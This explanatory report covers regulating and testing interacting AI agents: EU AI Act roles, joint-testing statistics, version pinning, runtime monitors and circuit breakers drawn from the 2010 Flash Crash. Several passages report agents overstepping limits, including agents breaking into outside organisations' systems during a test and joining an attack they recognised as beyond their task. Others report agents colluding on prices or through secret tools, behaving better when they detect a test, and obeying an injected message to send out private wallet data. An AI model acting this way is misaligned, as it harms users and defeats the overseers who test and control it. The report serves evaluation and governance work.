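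The answer is less certain for the screening tool. Suppose it contacts a university's agent to confirm an applicant's degree. Article 25(4) covers services that a high-risk system uses, so, read strictly, it would require an agreement with every university the tool might contact. Schnurr discusses a similar case, in which an agent calls a web service while running. The service's operator may not know that a high-risk system is using it. The open-source exception usually doesn't apply, because a free service is usually not open-source.

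The Act's preamble supports a narrower reading. It refers to components "incorporated by the provider into the AI system", which suggests that the integrator must have chosen the component and built it in. Article 25(4) would then not cover the university's agent.

The integrator would still have to prepare for bad answers from the university's agent. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from "their interaction with natural persons or other systems". The integrator might, for example, make the tool pass an unconfirmed degree to a clerk instead of rejecting the applicant. This is the Act's clearest rule about interactions between systems, but it binds only the integrator, who has no right to find out how the university's agent works.

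### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the chapter lists "coordination failures or collusion with other AI systems" among the sources of risk.

The Code also requires developers to test models as people will use them, including with tools and as part of larger systems. These tests must be open-ended enough to reveal unexpected behaviour. A developer could meet this requirement by having its model negotiate with copies of itself and with rival models. But Gardhouse and colleagues don't describe any duty to test a model alongside the specific models integrators combine it with, or to share the results with other developers.

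The Code also strictly limits which risks count. Developers must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For any other risk, they first decide whether it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, significant for the EU and able to spread at scale. Price collusion might not qualify, because a developer could argue that it isn't specific to advanced capabilities if a model as old as GPT-4 already kept prices high in the 2024 experiment by Fish and colleagues.

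The Code also covers who manages these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and checking that this management works. All four are roles within one company, so the orchestrator's developer and the reader's developer could each fill them properly and still have nobody responsible for how their models interact.

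The Code is voluntary. The preamble of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), states that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". This contradicts Gardhouse and colleagues, who write that a developer that follows the Code is presumed to comply with the Act. A developer can still rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate to show how it complies, but a regulator shouldn't treat signing a code as proof of compliance.

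### Whether the existing roles are enough

The Commission's claim that the definitions cover agents is convincing, but it doesn't address the main criticism. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes clear boundaries around each system, fairly stable risks and well-defined roles. They also argue that disclosure duties don't make up for divided responsibility when many companies shape an outcome.

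The examples only partly support this. The roles work well for the screening tool, because one integrator chose the components, sells the result and can demand help from its suppliers. They work badly for the hospital, where the combined system can become more dangerous even if each vendor complies. One solution would be to treat whoever connects the systems as the provider of the whole. Someone would then have a duty to test the combined system, but a hospital could be left with obligations designed for software companies.

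For the purchasing assistant, even if the Act named one company as provider for the whole negotiation, that company would have few duties, because the use isn't high-risk. The high-risk rules exist to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a bad deal on pump seals usually threatens none of them. Filling this gap would require a wider list of high-risk uses or a different law, such as competition law.

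Nannini and colleagues are more optimistic about the Act's structure. They say it addresses the risks of agents in principle, and they advise providers to start by listing everything an agent does, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Such a list would have helped the hospital's vendors, since the maker of the alarm system would have known whose updates to watch. But a provider can't list in advance the agents that an orchestrator will later find through A2A.

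They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. On this view, some combined systems are unlawful in high-risk uses rather than unregulated. A regulator could apply the same reasoning to a screening tool that freely recruits unknown agents, and require the integrator to restrict the tool to agents the integrator has tested.

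More guidance may settle some of these questions. A Commission notice, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, lists planned guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. Schnurr wants the guidelines to explain who is responsible when a risk arises only from how several systems work together.

### What applies now and who enforces it

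The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities weren't ready. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists AI used in employment among the postponed uses.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of developers of general-purpose models, including Article 53 |
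| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; most transparency rules |
| 2 August 2027 | Developers' duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

Article 25 is among the postponed rules, so the integrator has no right under the Act to a written agreement with the skills-test company until December 2027. It can already demand documentation from the models' developers. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives an integrator a reason to launch the screening tool early and to describe later changes as minor.

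Supervision is also divided between the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office supervises all general-purpose models and, with some exceptions, systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. National authorities supervise the purchasing assistant and the screening tool because these products use other companies' models. If the reader or the orchestrator misinterprets the other's output, the AI Office can examine each model and a national authority can examine the product, but they would have to cooperate to examine the failure as a whole.

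Capacity is limited at both the EU and national levels. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission who their central contact for supervision was, according to the Yicai article.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of the AI Office's powers concerns agents that got into other organisations' systems. The office has asked OpenAI about the July attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog post based on Euronews reporting, says the office was not satisfied with the documents the companies had volunteered. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen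 said the requests cover security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models. According to the Yicai article, the office can also evaluate models itself, order corrective measures and impose fines.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system reaches the market. If OpenAI was testing unreleased models, it could argue that the exemption covers everything that happened during the test.

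The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real-world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A test meant to stay inside a closed environment doesn't fit this definition well, even if the agents got out and a real company, Hugging Face, was involved. The Commission would have a stronger case if the models were already on the market, because the testing would then have come after their release.

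The Commission could also cite the preamble, which excuses some companies from a model developer's duties when they use their own model only internally, but not when the model has systemic risk. This suggests that the legislators did not think keeping a powerful model inside the company was enough to make it safe. However, the preamble doesn't settle whether a test counts as internal use.

Schnurr warns that developers would face heavy duties for routine tests if every outside trial counted as a release, but that a very generous exemption would weaken the Act. The Act provides a supervised route for real-world tests of high-risk systems, with a plan and safeguards, but no such route for general-purpose models.

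A sensible rule would exempt a test only while it stays contained, and hold the developer responsible once its agents reach someone else's systems. The Act does not currently contain a clear rule of this kind. Under the companies' reading, the Act would not have applied to the OpenAI agents in the July test if their models were still unreleased.

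## Testing a combination before release and after each model update

Joint evaluation, which means testing components from different organisations together, can reveal a mismatch such as the two meanings of "deadline" before it delays a delivery. For the purchasing assistant, the procedure could have seven steps:

1. List every component with its exact model version, instructions, tools and memory, and every kind of outside counterparty it may meet.
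2. Choose which combinations to test.
3. Write down, before the first run, what counts as a failure of the whole system.
4. Run the components together in a closed environment.
5. Insert faults and hostile counterparties.
6. Record every message and tool call as well as the result.
7. Decide which later changes will require a new test.

Reid and colleagues advise starting with few agents and few permitted actions, and adding realism as confidence in the controls grows. A joint test should run in a closed environment, with dummy accounts and money and no route to the internet, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test.

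### Defining failure for the whole system

For the manufacturer, failures might include ordering the wrong size, spending above the limit, disclosing the highest price it would pay, and not reaching an agreement by the day the plant needs the seals. Each type of failure needs its own maximum acceptable rate, because in a single average score, good results on one could hide bad results on another. The manufacturer might tolerate a late agreement in one negotiation out of fifty but no disclosure of its highest price.

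Testers need criteria for the messages between components as well as for the final output, because the output can look correct even when something went wrong along the way. *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three agents that prepare a software installation. The first passes on a verified software image, the second names a different image, and the third writes a complete, valid configuration file that omits the verified image. The file passes every check on the final output. In a privacy benchmark covered by *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, checks of the final output alone missed 41.7% of violations.

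They also need to know whether the interaction caused a failure. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 240 tasks that separates the possible causes. A model first works alone with all the facts, then in a team whose members behave well, and then in a team where one member causes trouble, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut. Only tasks that the model can solve alone count towards its score. Across 19 recent models, scores fell by 20.2 to 46.6 percentage points when a teammate caused trouble.

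A regulator could ask an integrator for the same three results. If the assistant fails alone, the fault is probably in a component. If it fails only with a well-behaved sales agent, the problem is probably in how the two communicate. If it fails only with a difficult one, it is vulnerable to pressure.

### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose the integrator runs the assistant against the sales agent 300 times without a failure. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the pair fails in a share $p$ of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence:

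$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 runs, the bound on the failure rate is about 1%, so a manufacturer that places 200 orders a day could still have two failures a day. Bounding the rate at one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs of this one combination without a failure, so a spending limit is usually the cheaper protection against rare but serious harms.

If one of the runs fails, the integrator needs about 470 runs in total to support the same 1% bound. Fixing the fault restarts the count, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

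The runs also have to be independent. If an integrator writes ten negotiation scenarios and runs each 30 times, the repeats add nothing when each scenario either always fails or never does. Ten scenarios without a failure then only put an upper bound of about 26% on the share of scenarios that fail. Running 300 different scenarios would give much better evidence.

The work multiplies when many models can meet. Suppose a marketplace admits agents built on 20 models.

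| What the operator tests | Combinations | Runs at 300 each |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of different models | 190 | 57,000 |
| Every choice of buyer's model and seller's model, including the same model on both sides | 400 | 120,000 |
| Every group of three different models | 1,140 | 342,000 |

Even 57,000 runs, 300 for each of the 190 pairs, would miss some pairs that fail. If every pair failed 1% of the time, about nine would pass all 300 runs by chance.

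### Choosing the combinations

The operator can avoid most of this work if it only needs the average failure rate, which is enough to estimate total losses. It could draw 300 negotiations at random, with each pair appearing as often as it is expected to trade. If none failed, the upper bound on the average failure rate would be about 1%. But a pair that handles 0.5% of trade and always fails would have a 22% chance of not appearing in the sample. A supplier whose agent belongs to that pair would lose every deal, so a regulator who cares about the worst case has to test each pair separately.

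As a compromise, the operator could test the riskiest pairs most, ranking them by how much money they handle, how often they meet and whether anyone can reverse their mistakes. It might give the top 15 pairs 300 runs each and the other 175 pairs 20 runs each, which makes 8,000 runs instead of 57,000. But a low-ranked pair that fails 5% of the time would have a 36% chance of passing all 20 runs. The operator would also have tested no groups of three, and tests of pairs can understate how often larger groups fail.

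Tests of single models can't reliably fill these gaps, because two models can do worse together than either does with a copy of itself. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) reports this result for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini. It also matters which model takes which role. In one set of results from *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026), a pair of models scored 66.7% when GPT-5.4 carried out the other model's plans and 76.7% when they swapped roles. The table therefore gives the number of choices of buyer and seller (400) as well as the number of pairs (190).

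Mixing models isn't always harmful. In the same experiments, a mixed team did best on every benchmark. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compared six mixed teams with teams of identical models. All six coordinated less well, by 3.3 percentage points on average, but they usually did better on the rest of the work, so five finished within 0.8 points of their baseline overall.

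The newest models may need less testing for simple misunderstandings. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), different coding agents wrote programs to play cooperative games, and the programs mostly worked well together even though they weren't designed as a pair. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 made the best pairing, though some other pairings lost points. But both players in these games want the same result, so the finding is little evidence of how a buyer and a seller would interact.

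### Simulated or real counterparties

The integrator can test against a script, a simulated agent or the supplier's real agent. Wu and colleagues use a scripted teammate. Judge models classify each message from the tested model, and the script selects a prewritten reply. The teammate's facts and possible replies stay the same in every run, which makes it easier to compare two versions of a product. But a script can't reveal a strategy that its writer didn't think of, so their benchmark also includes live models as teammates.

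When the real counterparties are unknown, Reid and colleagues suggest simulating a range of plausible ones, such as copies of the integrator's own agent. They consider this weaker evidence than a joint test because it depends on guesses about how other companies build their agents. Copies are particularly poor at revealing misunderstandings. A copy of the purchasing assistant would probably read "deadline" the same way the original does, so the two would pass a test that the assistant and the supplier's agent would fail.

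The 2024 Concordia Contest offers a better way to choose simulated counterparties. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes how contestants developed agents on public scenarios and the organisers then scored the agents on scenarios the contestants hadn't seen. The counterparties included stubborn, naively generous and conditionally cooperative characters. In some runs, copies of the contestant's agent made up most of the group, while in others the agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the others' customs. Finally, the best five agents played each other. Some agents negotiated moderately well but struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm.

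A marketplace could test a new sales agent with only a few sellers using it and again with most sellers using it, because the agent might behave well in the first case but cause trouble in the second.

Testing with the supplier's real agent requires an environment that both companies can access. A private environment is quicker to set up and keeps the integrator's designs secret, but the supplier may reasonably refuse to put its agent there, because a buyer who could rerun the sales agent hundreds of times could work out the lowest price it accepts. In a shared environment, a neutral operator could run the agents with invented price limits and tell each company only about failures that involve its own agent.

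Reid and colleagues describe a shared environment as the foundation for joint testing and note that initiatives to build such environments have begun. Companies could learn to pass a fixed set of shared tests, so the operator should keep some private. Wu and colleagues, for example, publish 160 of their tasks and withhold 80.

### Faults and hostile counterparties

Testers learn little about how a system handles faults from a run in which everything works. Reid and colleagues recommend inserting faults wherever components meet, including a missing sub-agent, a delayed reply, a corrupted intermediate result, and conflicting outputs from two tools. The tester then records whether the system contains the fault, makes it worse, or recovers.

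*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) provides open-source software for measuring how far an attack spreads among agents. The software is built on Inspect, the testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute, and covers browser use, desktop use, programming, customer service and resource sharing. A judge gives each agent 0 if it refused the attack, 0.5 if it planned harmful steps and 1 if it carried them out. The average score is the attack's depth. If one of four agents carries out an attack, another plans to and two refuse, the depth is $(1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.375$. The attack also counts as successful because at least one agent carried it out.

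The researchers used ORBIT to compare four defences. On a programming task, checking each action separately cut the success rate of attacks through a compromised agent by 60 percentage points. The same checks gave no measurable protection against colluding agents, and none of the defences worked against every threat tested. A regulator therefore shouldn't accept a good result against one kind of attack as evidence about another. The attacks also followed fixed templates, but a real attacker would adapt.

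Researchers use exploratory exercises to look for failures that nobody has thought of yet, which measured tests like these cannot count. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had memory and communication channels in a live laboratory. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, posted in forums, exchanged messages and traded.

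One message on that platform told an agent to send back its principal's private wallet data and pass the instructions on. All six agents in the test group received the message and complied. It then circulated for more than twelve minutes and used over 100 model calls, billed to the victims. In another attack, three fake accounts contacted an agent about the same invented audit and named each other as references. Many agents checked with the references and then disclosed information. Testing any of these agents alone would not have revealed either failure.

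Microsoft Research also saw a few agents adopt cautious habits that slowed the attacks. The exercise doesn't show how common such failures are, because attackers chose the situations and the newest agents ran on GPT-5-class models. An integrator can use exploratory tests to find possible failures and then add each one to the measured test.

### What agents can do and what they tend to do

A capability test checks whether agents can do something when the tester instructs or helps them to do it, while a tendency test shows what they do under ordinary instructions. The two can give very different results. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), ten copies of one model worked on tasks where they could help each other without losing anything. Copies of OpenAI's o3-mini achieved 50% of what perfect play would have, while copies of the more capable o3 achieved only 17%.

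That experiment covered only eight models. Wu and colleagues tested more and newer models and found that general capability predicts much of how well a model works in a team. Even so, models with almost the same capability differed by up to 11 points.

Agents may also break rules they recognise. Wu and colleagues cite METR's finding that the OpenAI agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task but joined it anyway, partly because of "a general inclination to help their 'peers'". Asking agents beforehand what they will do is therefore a poor test of their behaviour, as it was with the pricing agents.

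Testers can measure agents' tendency to collude by giving them an opportunity and recording whether they take it. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) describes simulated games in which agents could adopt a secret tool that gave them an unfair advantage. The researchers also offered harmless tools for comparison, since an agent might try anything new. A marketplace could similarly give test sellers a private channel and record whether they use it to discuss prices.

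The right test depends on the rule. A limit on hazardous abilities requires a capability test, because a malicious user would give the agents whatever instructions work. For price matching, how the agents tend to behave matters more, since most suppliers will just tell their agents to earn a profit. A clean result in 300 ordinary negotiations shows only this tendency, because it doesn't test what the agents could do if someone asked.

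### How a clean result can mislead

An agent may notice that it is being tested. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise run by government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission. In the part on fraud and data leaks, participants gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The larger model passed about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller about 23%, although some failures were technical rather than unsafe. In English, the agents appeared to realise at least seven times that the environment was simulated. Some of them carried out a harmful task while warning against doing it in reality, so noticing a test can also make an agent look worse than it is.

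The greater danger is that an agent behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose the supplier's agent overstates its stock in 5% of real negotiations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of tests. It would misbehave in 0.25% of test runs and have a 47% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If it did, the integrator would report a failure rate below 1% when the real rate was 5%. A supplier could produce the same result by submitting a more cautious version of its agent for testing than the one it uses in sales. Testers can reduce both risks by using realistic tasks, recording which version they tested, and comparing the results with logs of real negotiations.

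The judge can also be wrong. When Seah and colleagues had two models grade the agents, one disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient than the humans. If a judge misses half of all failures, 300 runs that it marks as clean support an upper bound of 2% on the failure rate instead of 1%. People should therefore check a sample of the runs that passed.

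A test result also becomes unreliable when the environment changes. In its simulated marketplace, Microsoft found that leading models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 were nearly immune to attacks through hidden instructions. On the larger agent network, even models such as GPT-5 struggled. The two settings used different models and attacks, so the size of the network may not explain the whole difference. But Wu and colleagues also found that models that resisted one troublesome teammate could give in to collective pressure in larger teams, which led to more unsafe approvals.

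In the tests by Mazumder and colleagues, the way the agents were connected explained between 7% and 40% of the variation in whether marked information reached the last agent. Information was more likely to be lost where one agent had to combine conflicting messages from several others. The tests used small, older models, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. An integrator that rearranges the same components should still treat the result as a new system.

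Gradient Institute's *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025) defines validity as whether an assessment measures what it is meant to measure. Repeating an unrealistic test makes its estimate more precise without making the test valid.

### Model updates

A combined system can change even when the integrator has changed nothing. Developers often offer a hosted model under two kinds of name. An alias such as "gpt-4o" refers to whichever version the developer currently assigns to it, while a snapshot such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" stays on one version. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) reports that the major developers all make this distinction, and it advises companies to use the snapshot and record it with every run. This practice is called version pinning.

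Pinning a model version prevents most unexpected changes, but not all. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites three faults in 2025 that worsened Claude Sonnet 4's answers without changing the interface customers used. One of them misrouted up to 16% of requests. Pinning might not have helped, because the fault was in the system that delivers the model. In the paper's small trial, a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a security test the next. An unannounced change may have caused the failure, but ordinary variation between answers could also explain it.

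The manufacturer can't keep the supplier's model on a fixed version either. The sales agent may change overnight, and the first sign might be a different style of offer.

An integrator can detect silent changes with regression tests, which repeat a fixed set of cases after every update and at regular intervals. *RADE* (2026) recommends adding a fresh set of cases each time and proposes a simple measure of change:

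$$D = \frac{\text{cases where the old and new versions choose different outcomes}}{\text{all cases}}$$

An outcome is a type of action, such as placing an order, declining or asking a person. If the assistant chooses a different type of action in 30 of 500 cases after the update, $D$ is 6%. The integrator also needs a baseline, because results vary between runs even without an update. If the old version differs from itself in 4% of cases when run twice, only part of the 6% is likely to come from the update. $D$ doesn't count an order for the wrong seal as a change if both versions placed an order, so the integrator has to check correctness separately.

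Chishti and colleagues propose automatically blocking any update that breaks a written requirement. For the purchasing assistant, the requirements could be that every order states a size, no order exceeds the limit, and at least 95% of negotiations finish on time. Separate requirements matter because a new version can improve on average but get worse at the one task a product depends on. In Chishti and colleagues' trial, database and login functions remained stable across Claude versions, but tasks with a strict output format failed more often, and a failure of that kind could break a structured handoff.

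Problems are harder to trace when two things change at once. *AI Assurance* (2026) rates a simultaneous change of model and instructions as the riskiest case and recommends testing each change separately before testing both. If the developers of the orchestrator and reader models release updates in the same week, the integrator should test each new model with the old version of the other before testing the two new models together. This is possible only while the old versions are available.

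Pinning a version works only until the developer withdraws it. Developers announce withdrawal dates, so this change is at least visible. To be useful, the notice period has to be longer than the retest. Testing six combinations 300 times each takes 60 hours if each run lasts 20 minutes and ten run at once. Finding a fault, fixing it and arranging a second test with the supplier could take weeks. A rule could therefore require developers to keep the old and new versions available together for a minimum period, with an exception for urgent security fixes.

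Developers currently offer less help with deciding what to retest. Chishti and colleagues find that they publish release notes about general improvements but rarely disclose which behaviours have become worse. Retesting everything would be impractical. If each of the marketplace's 20 models changed four times a year, repeating 300 runs for all 19 pairs that include the changed model would take

$$20 \times 4 \times 19 \times 300 = 456{,}000$$

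runs a year, eight times the original test. Most updates should therefore trigger a short regression test first, with a full test only if the results differ or the combination is a critical one.

| Change | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| A new version of a model in the product | Regression test, then a full test of critical combinations |
| An unexplained shift in regular regression results | Return to a pinned version if possible; investigate before resuming |
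| A new tool, a larger memory or a higher spending limit | Fault and attack tests that use the new power |
| More agents, or new connections between them | Full test of the new arrangement |
| A new kind of counterparty, or many more of a familiar kind | New scenarios with those counterparties |
| An incident or near miss | Add the case to the regression set and retest every combination it could affect |

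### Who runs the tests and who pays

The integrator should pay for testing the combinations inside its own product, because it chose them and profits from them. Developers would have to provide access to their models, keep old versions available and warn of updates. A regulator could also charge developers for the retests that their updates cause. That would give them a reason to release fewer disruptive updates, but it could discourage them from fixing safety problems.

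For negotiations between companies, Reid and colleagues suggest making joint testing a condition of the shared agreement. A marketplace operator could run the tests and recover the cost through fees. If each run cost €2, testing all 190 pairs would cost €114,000. That is a lot for one small integrator, but split among 1,000 participants it comes to €114 each. The operator would have some incentive to pass agents that bring it business, so an outside evaluator should be able to repeat its tests.

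Nobody has a commercial reason to test accidental interactions, such as a hundred purchasing assistants responding to one shortage notice. A public body would probably have to run these tests, using either public money or a levy on developers and marketplaces. Governments have some experience of joint testing, but the exercise on fraud and data leaks tested agents one at a time. Participants also ran each task only once per model and language, which is too few runs to bound the failure rate for any one task.

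Taking part in such an exercise doesn't make an evaluator independent. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined the three joint exercises that the international network of AI safety institutes has published. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the exercise on agents, Kenya wrote new tasks and translated others, but there is no record that it ran a model. The researchers also studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computers, data and model access it needed were at most partly independent.

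The same problem could arise if a developer supported a joint test by giving the evaluator free access to its model, since it could withdraw that access after a bad result. A regulator could require funding and access to be guaranteed in advance. It could also let the evaluator choose the cases, repeat the runs and publish the results without the developer's approval.

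## Monitoring and halting interactions while they run

Tests cover only the counterparties and conditions that testers thought to include, so someone also has to watch a combined system while it runs and be able to stop it. The usual tool is a circuit breaker, an automatic rule that slows or halts activity when a measurement crosses a threshold.

| Level | What to measure | Who holds the data | What triggers action | Who can order a halt |
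|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Spending, number of actions, use of permissions | The deployer, and often the integrator | A fixed limit | The deployer |
| One platform | Patterns across participants, such as matching price moves | The platform operator | A departure from normal behaviour | The operator, under its terms of use |
| Several platforms | Total orders, price moves and repeated messages | Each operator holds a part | A combined total | Usually nobody, unless a law gives an authority that power |

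### Limits on one agent

Suppose the purchasing assistant starts to place mistaken orders as fast as it can. The most it can spend before someone stops it is

$$L = r \times v \times t$$

where $r$ is the number of orders it may place per hour, $v$ is the highest value of an order and $t$ is the time until someone intervenes. At ten orders an hour, €5,000 an order and two hours, that is €100,000. A daily limit of €20,000 stops the assistant after four such orders, even if nobody notices until the evening. The manufacturer should also set a limit for all its agents together, because ten assistants with €20,000 each could spend €200,000.

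Permission limits restrict what an agent may do. For example, the assistant might be able to read a supplier's bank details but not change them.

An agent must not be able to bypass these limits. If the assistant can also order by email, it can avoid a limit in the ordering system. The monitoring design by de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues requires every important action to pass through a checkpoint that can block it.

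### Patterns on one platform

A marketplace operator can see every seller's prices. Suppose that when one seller raises its price, 20% of its rivals normally match the rise within an hour, 30% cut their own price and 50% do nothing. One week, 60% match the rise, 10% cut their price and 30% do nothing. The group's behavior has changed, even though no seller has exceeded its individual limit.

To detect such changes, de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose the score

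$$M_2 = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{JS}}(\text{observed}, \text{expected})}{\log 2}$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The score is 1 if behaviour is exactly as expected and 0 if the two distributions don't overlap. In the example it is about 0.87. Even a tripling of price matching therefore leaves the score fairly close to 1, so the operator has to learn from past data which scores are unusual.

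In one simulation, a monitor of this kind raised an alarm earlier than one triggered only by a prohibited outcome. The researchers designed the drift in behaviour themselves, so the result may not carry over to a real market.

The operator also has to decide what prices to expect. If the sellers' agents have kept prices high since the marketplace opened, those prices will look normal. A rise in the cost of rubber could also make honest sellers raise their prices together, so an alarm about matching prices should lead to an inquiry rather than a halt. An operator that earns commission on every sale may be slow to act, so a regulator should be able to inspect the alarms and the operator's responses.

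### Totals across several platforms

Suppose the supplier with 20,000 pump seals lists them on three marketplaces, and the hundred assistants that each want 400 split evenly among them. Each marketplace receives orders for about 13,300 seals, which is less than the stock, so no operator sees that the orders total twice the stock.

Securities markets have the longest experience with this problem, because the same shares trade on many exchanges and programs place much of the trade.

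### The Flash Crash of 2010

Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the official report on the crash of 6 May 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

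Volume was a poor guide to how many buyers there were because high-speed trading firms were passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Under the 9% rule, that activity alone would have let the program sell about 2,400 more contracts in the next minute.

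A monitor looking for unusual conduct by the high-speed firms might have found nothing. Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records of every trade, found that these firms' trading pattern didn't change when prices fell. The firms that normally stand between buyers and sellers had too little capacity. Their combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, while 75,000 were for sale.

By 2:45:28, buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their morning level. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange, CME, then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard is triggered when a cascade of waiting orders would move the price by more than a set amount, at that time six index points. Traders could add, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place. An auction then set the reopening price, and the E-mini soon began to recover.

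Many individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

Slowing trading on one exchange may have made matters worse on others. The TRADE reported in an early account that when the New York Stock Exchange slowed its trading, electronic exchanges bypassed it and sent orders to venues that quickly ran out of buyers.

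### Current thresholds in US markets

The US already had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, but none tripped during the flash crash of 6 May, according to the official report, quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report*. The exchanges therefore added a pause for individual shares. At first, trading in an S&P 500 share stopped for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to Investment Executive's *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 'flash crash'*. About 30 of these shares had fallen that far on 6 May. Price bands, which block trades outside a moving price range, later replaced this rule.

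| Rule | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous close | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| Market-wide, level 2 | S&P 500 falls 13% | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| Market-wide, level 3 | S&P 500 falls 20% | No more trading that day |
| Price bands for single shares | 5%, 10%, 20% or more from the average of the last five minutes, depending on the share | No trades outside the band; a five-minute pause if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds |
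| Overnight price bands | 20% beyond the evening's reference prices | No trades outside the band; no automatic pause |

The new overnight bands were expected to start on 6 December 2026, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). Major exchanges planned to begin overnight trading the same day, as ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports. If a share closes at $100 and last trades at $104 in the early evening, its overnight band runs from $80 (20% below the lower price) to $124.80 (20% above the higher price). The exchange that lists the share can also halt trading in the share for the rest of the night. The exchanges will use data from this first phase to propose permanent rules.

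The listing exchange calculates the band, a central data service distributes it, and every venue open overnight must have procedures to prevent trades outside it. Traders therefore can't escape the limit by moving to another venue. Marketplaces for agents could divide the work the same way, with one body setting a threshold for a product and all the marketplaces enforcing it.

### What EU rules require of trading firms

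EU law places duties on each firm that trades by algorithm as well as on exchanges. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires firms to:

- test algorithms away from live trading, and set limits on the price, value and number of orders before launch
- check every year that their systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months
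- block orders that exceed set prices or sizes
- switch off a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee switches it back on
- produce an alert within five seconds of a suspicious event
- be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, and know which algorithm, trader or client sent each one.

The last duty is usually called a kill switch. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, has confirmed that the switch must reach every venue where the firm has orders. But the switch covers only that firm's orders, so it can't stop a feedback loop among several firms.

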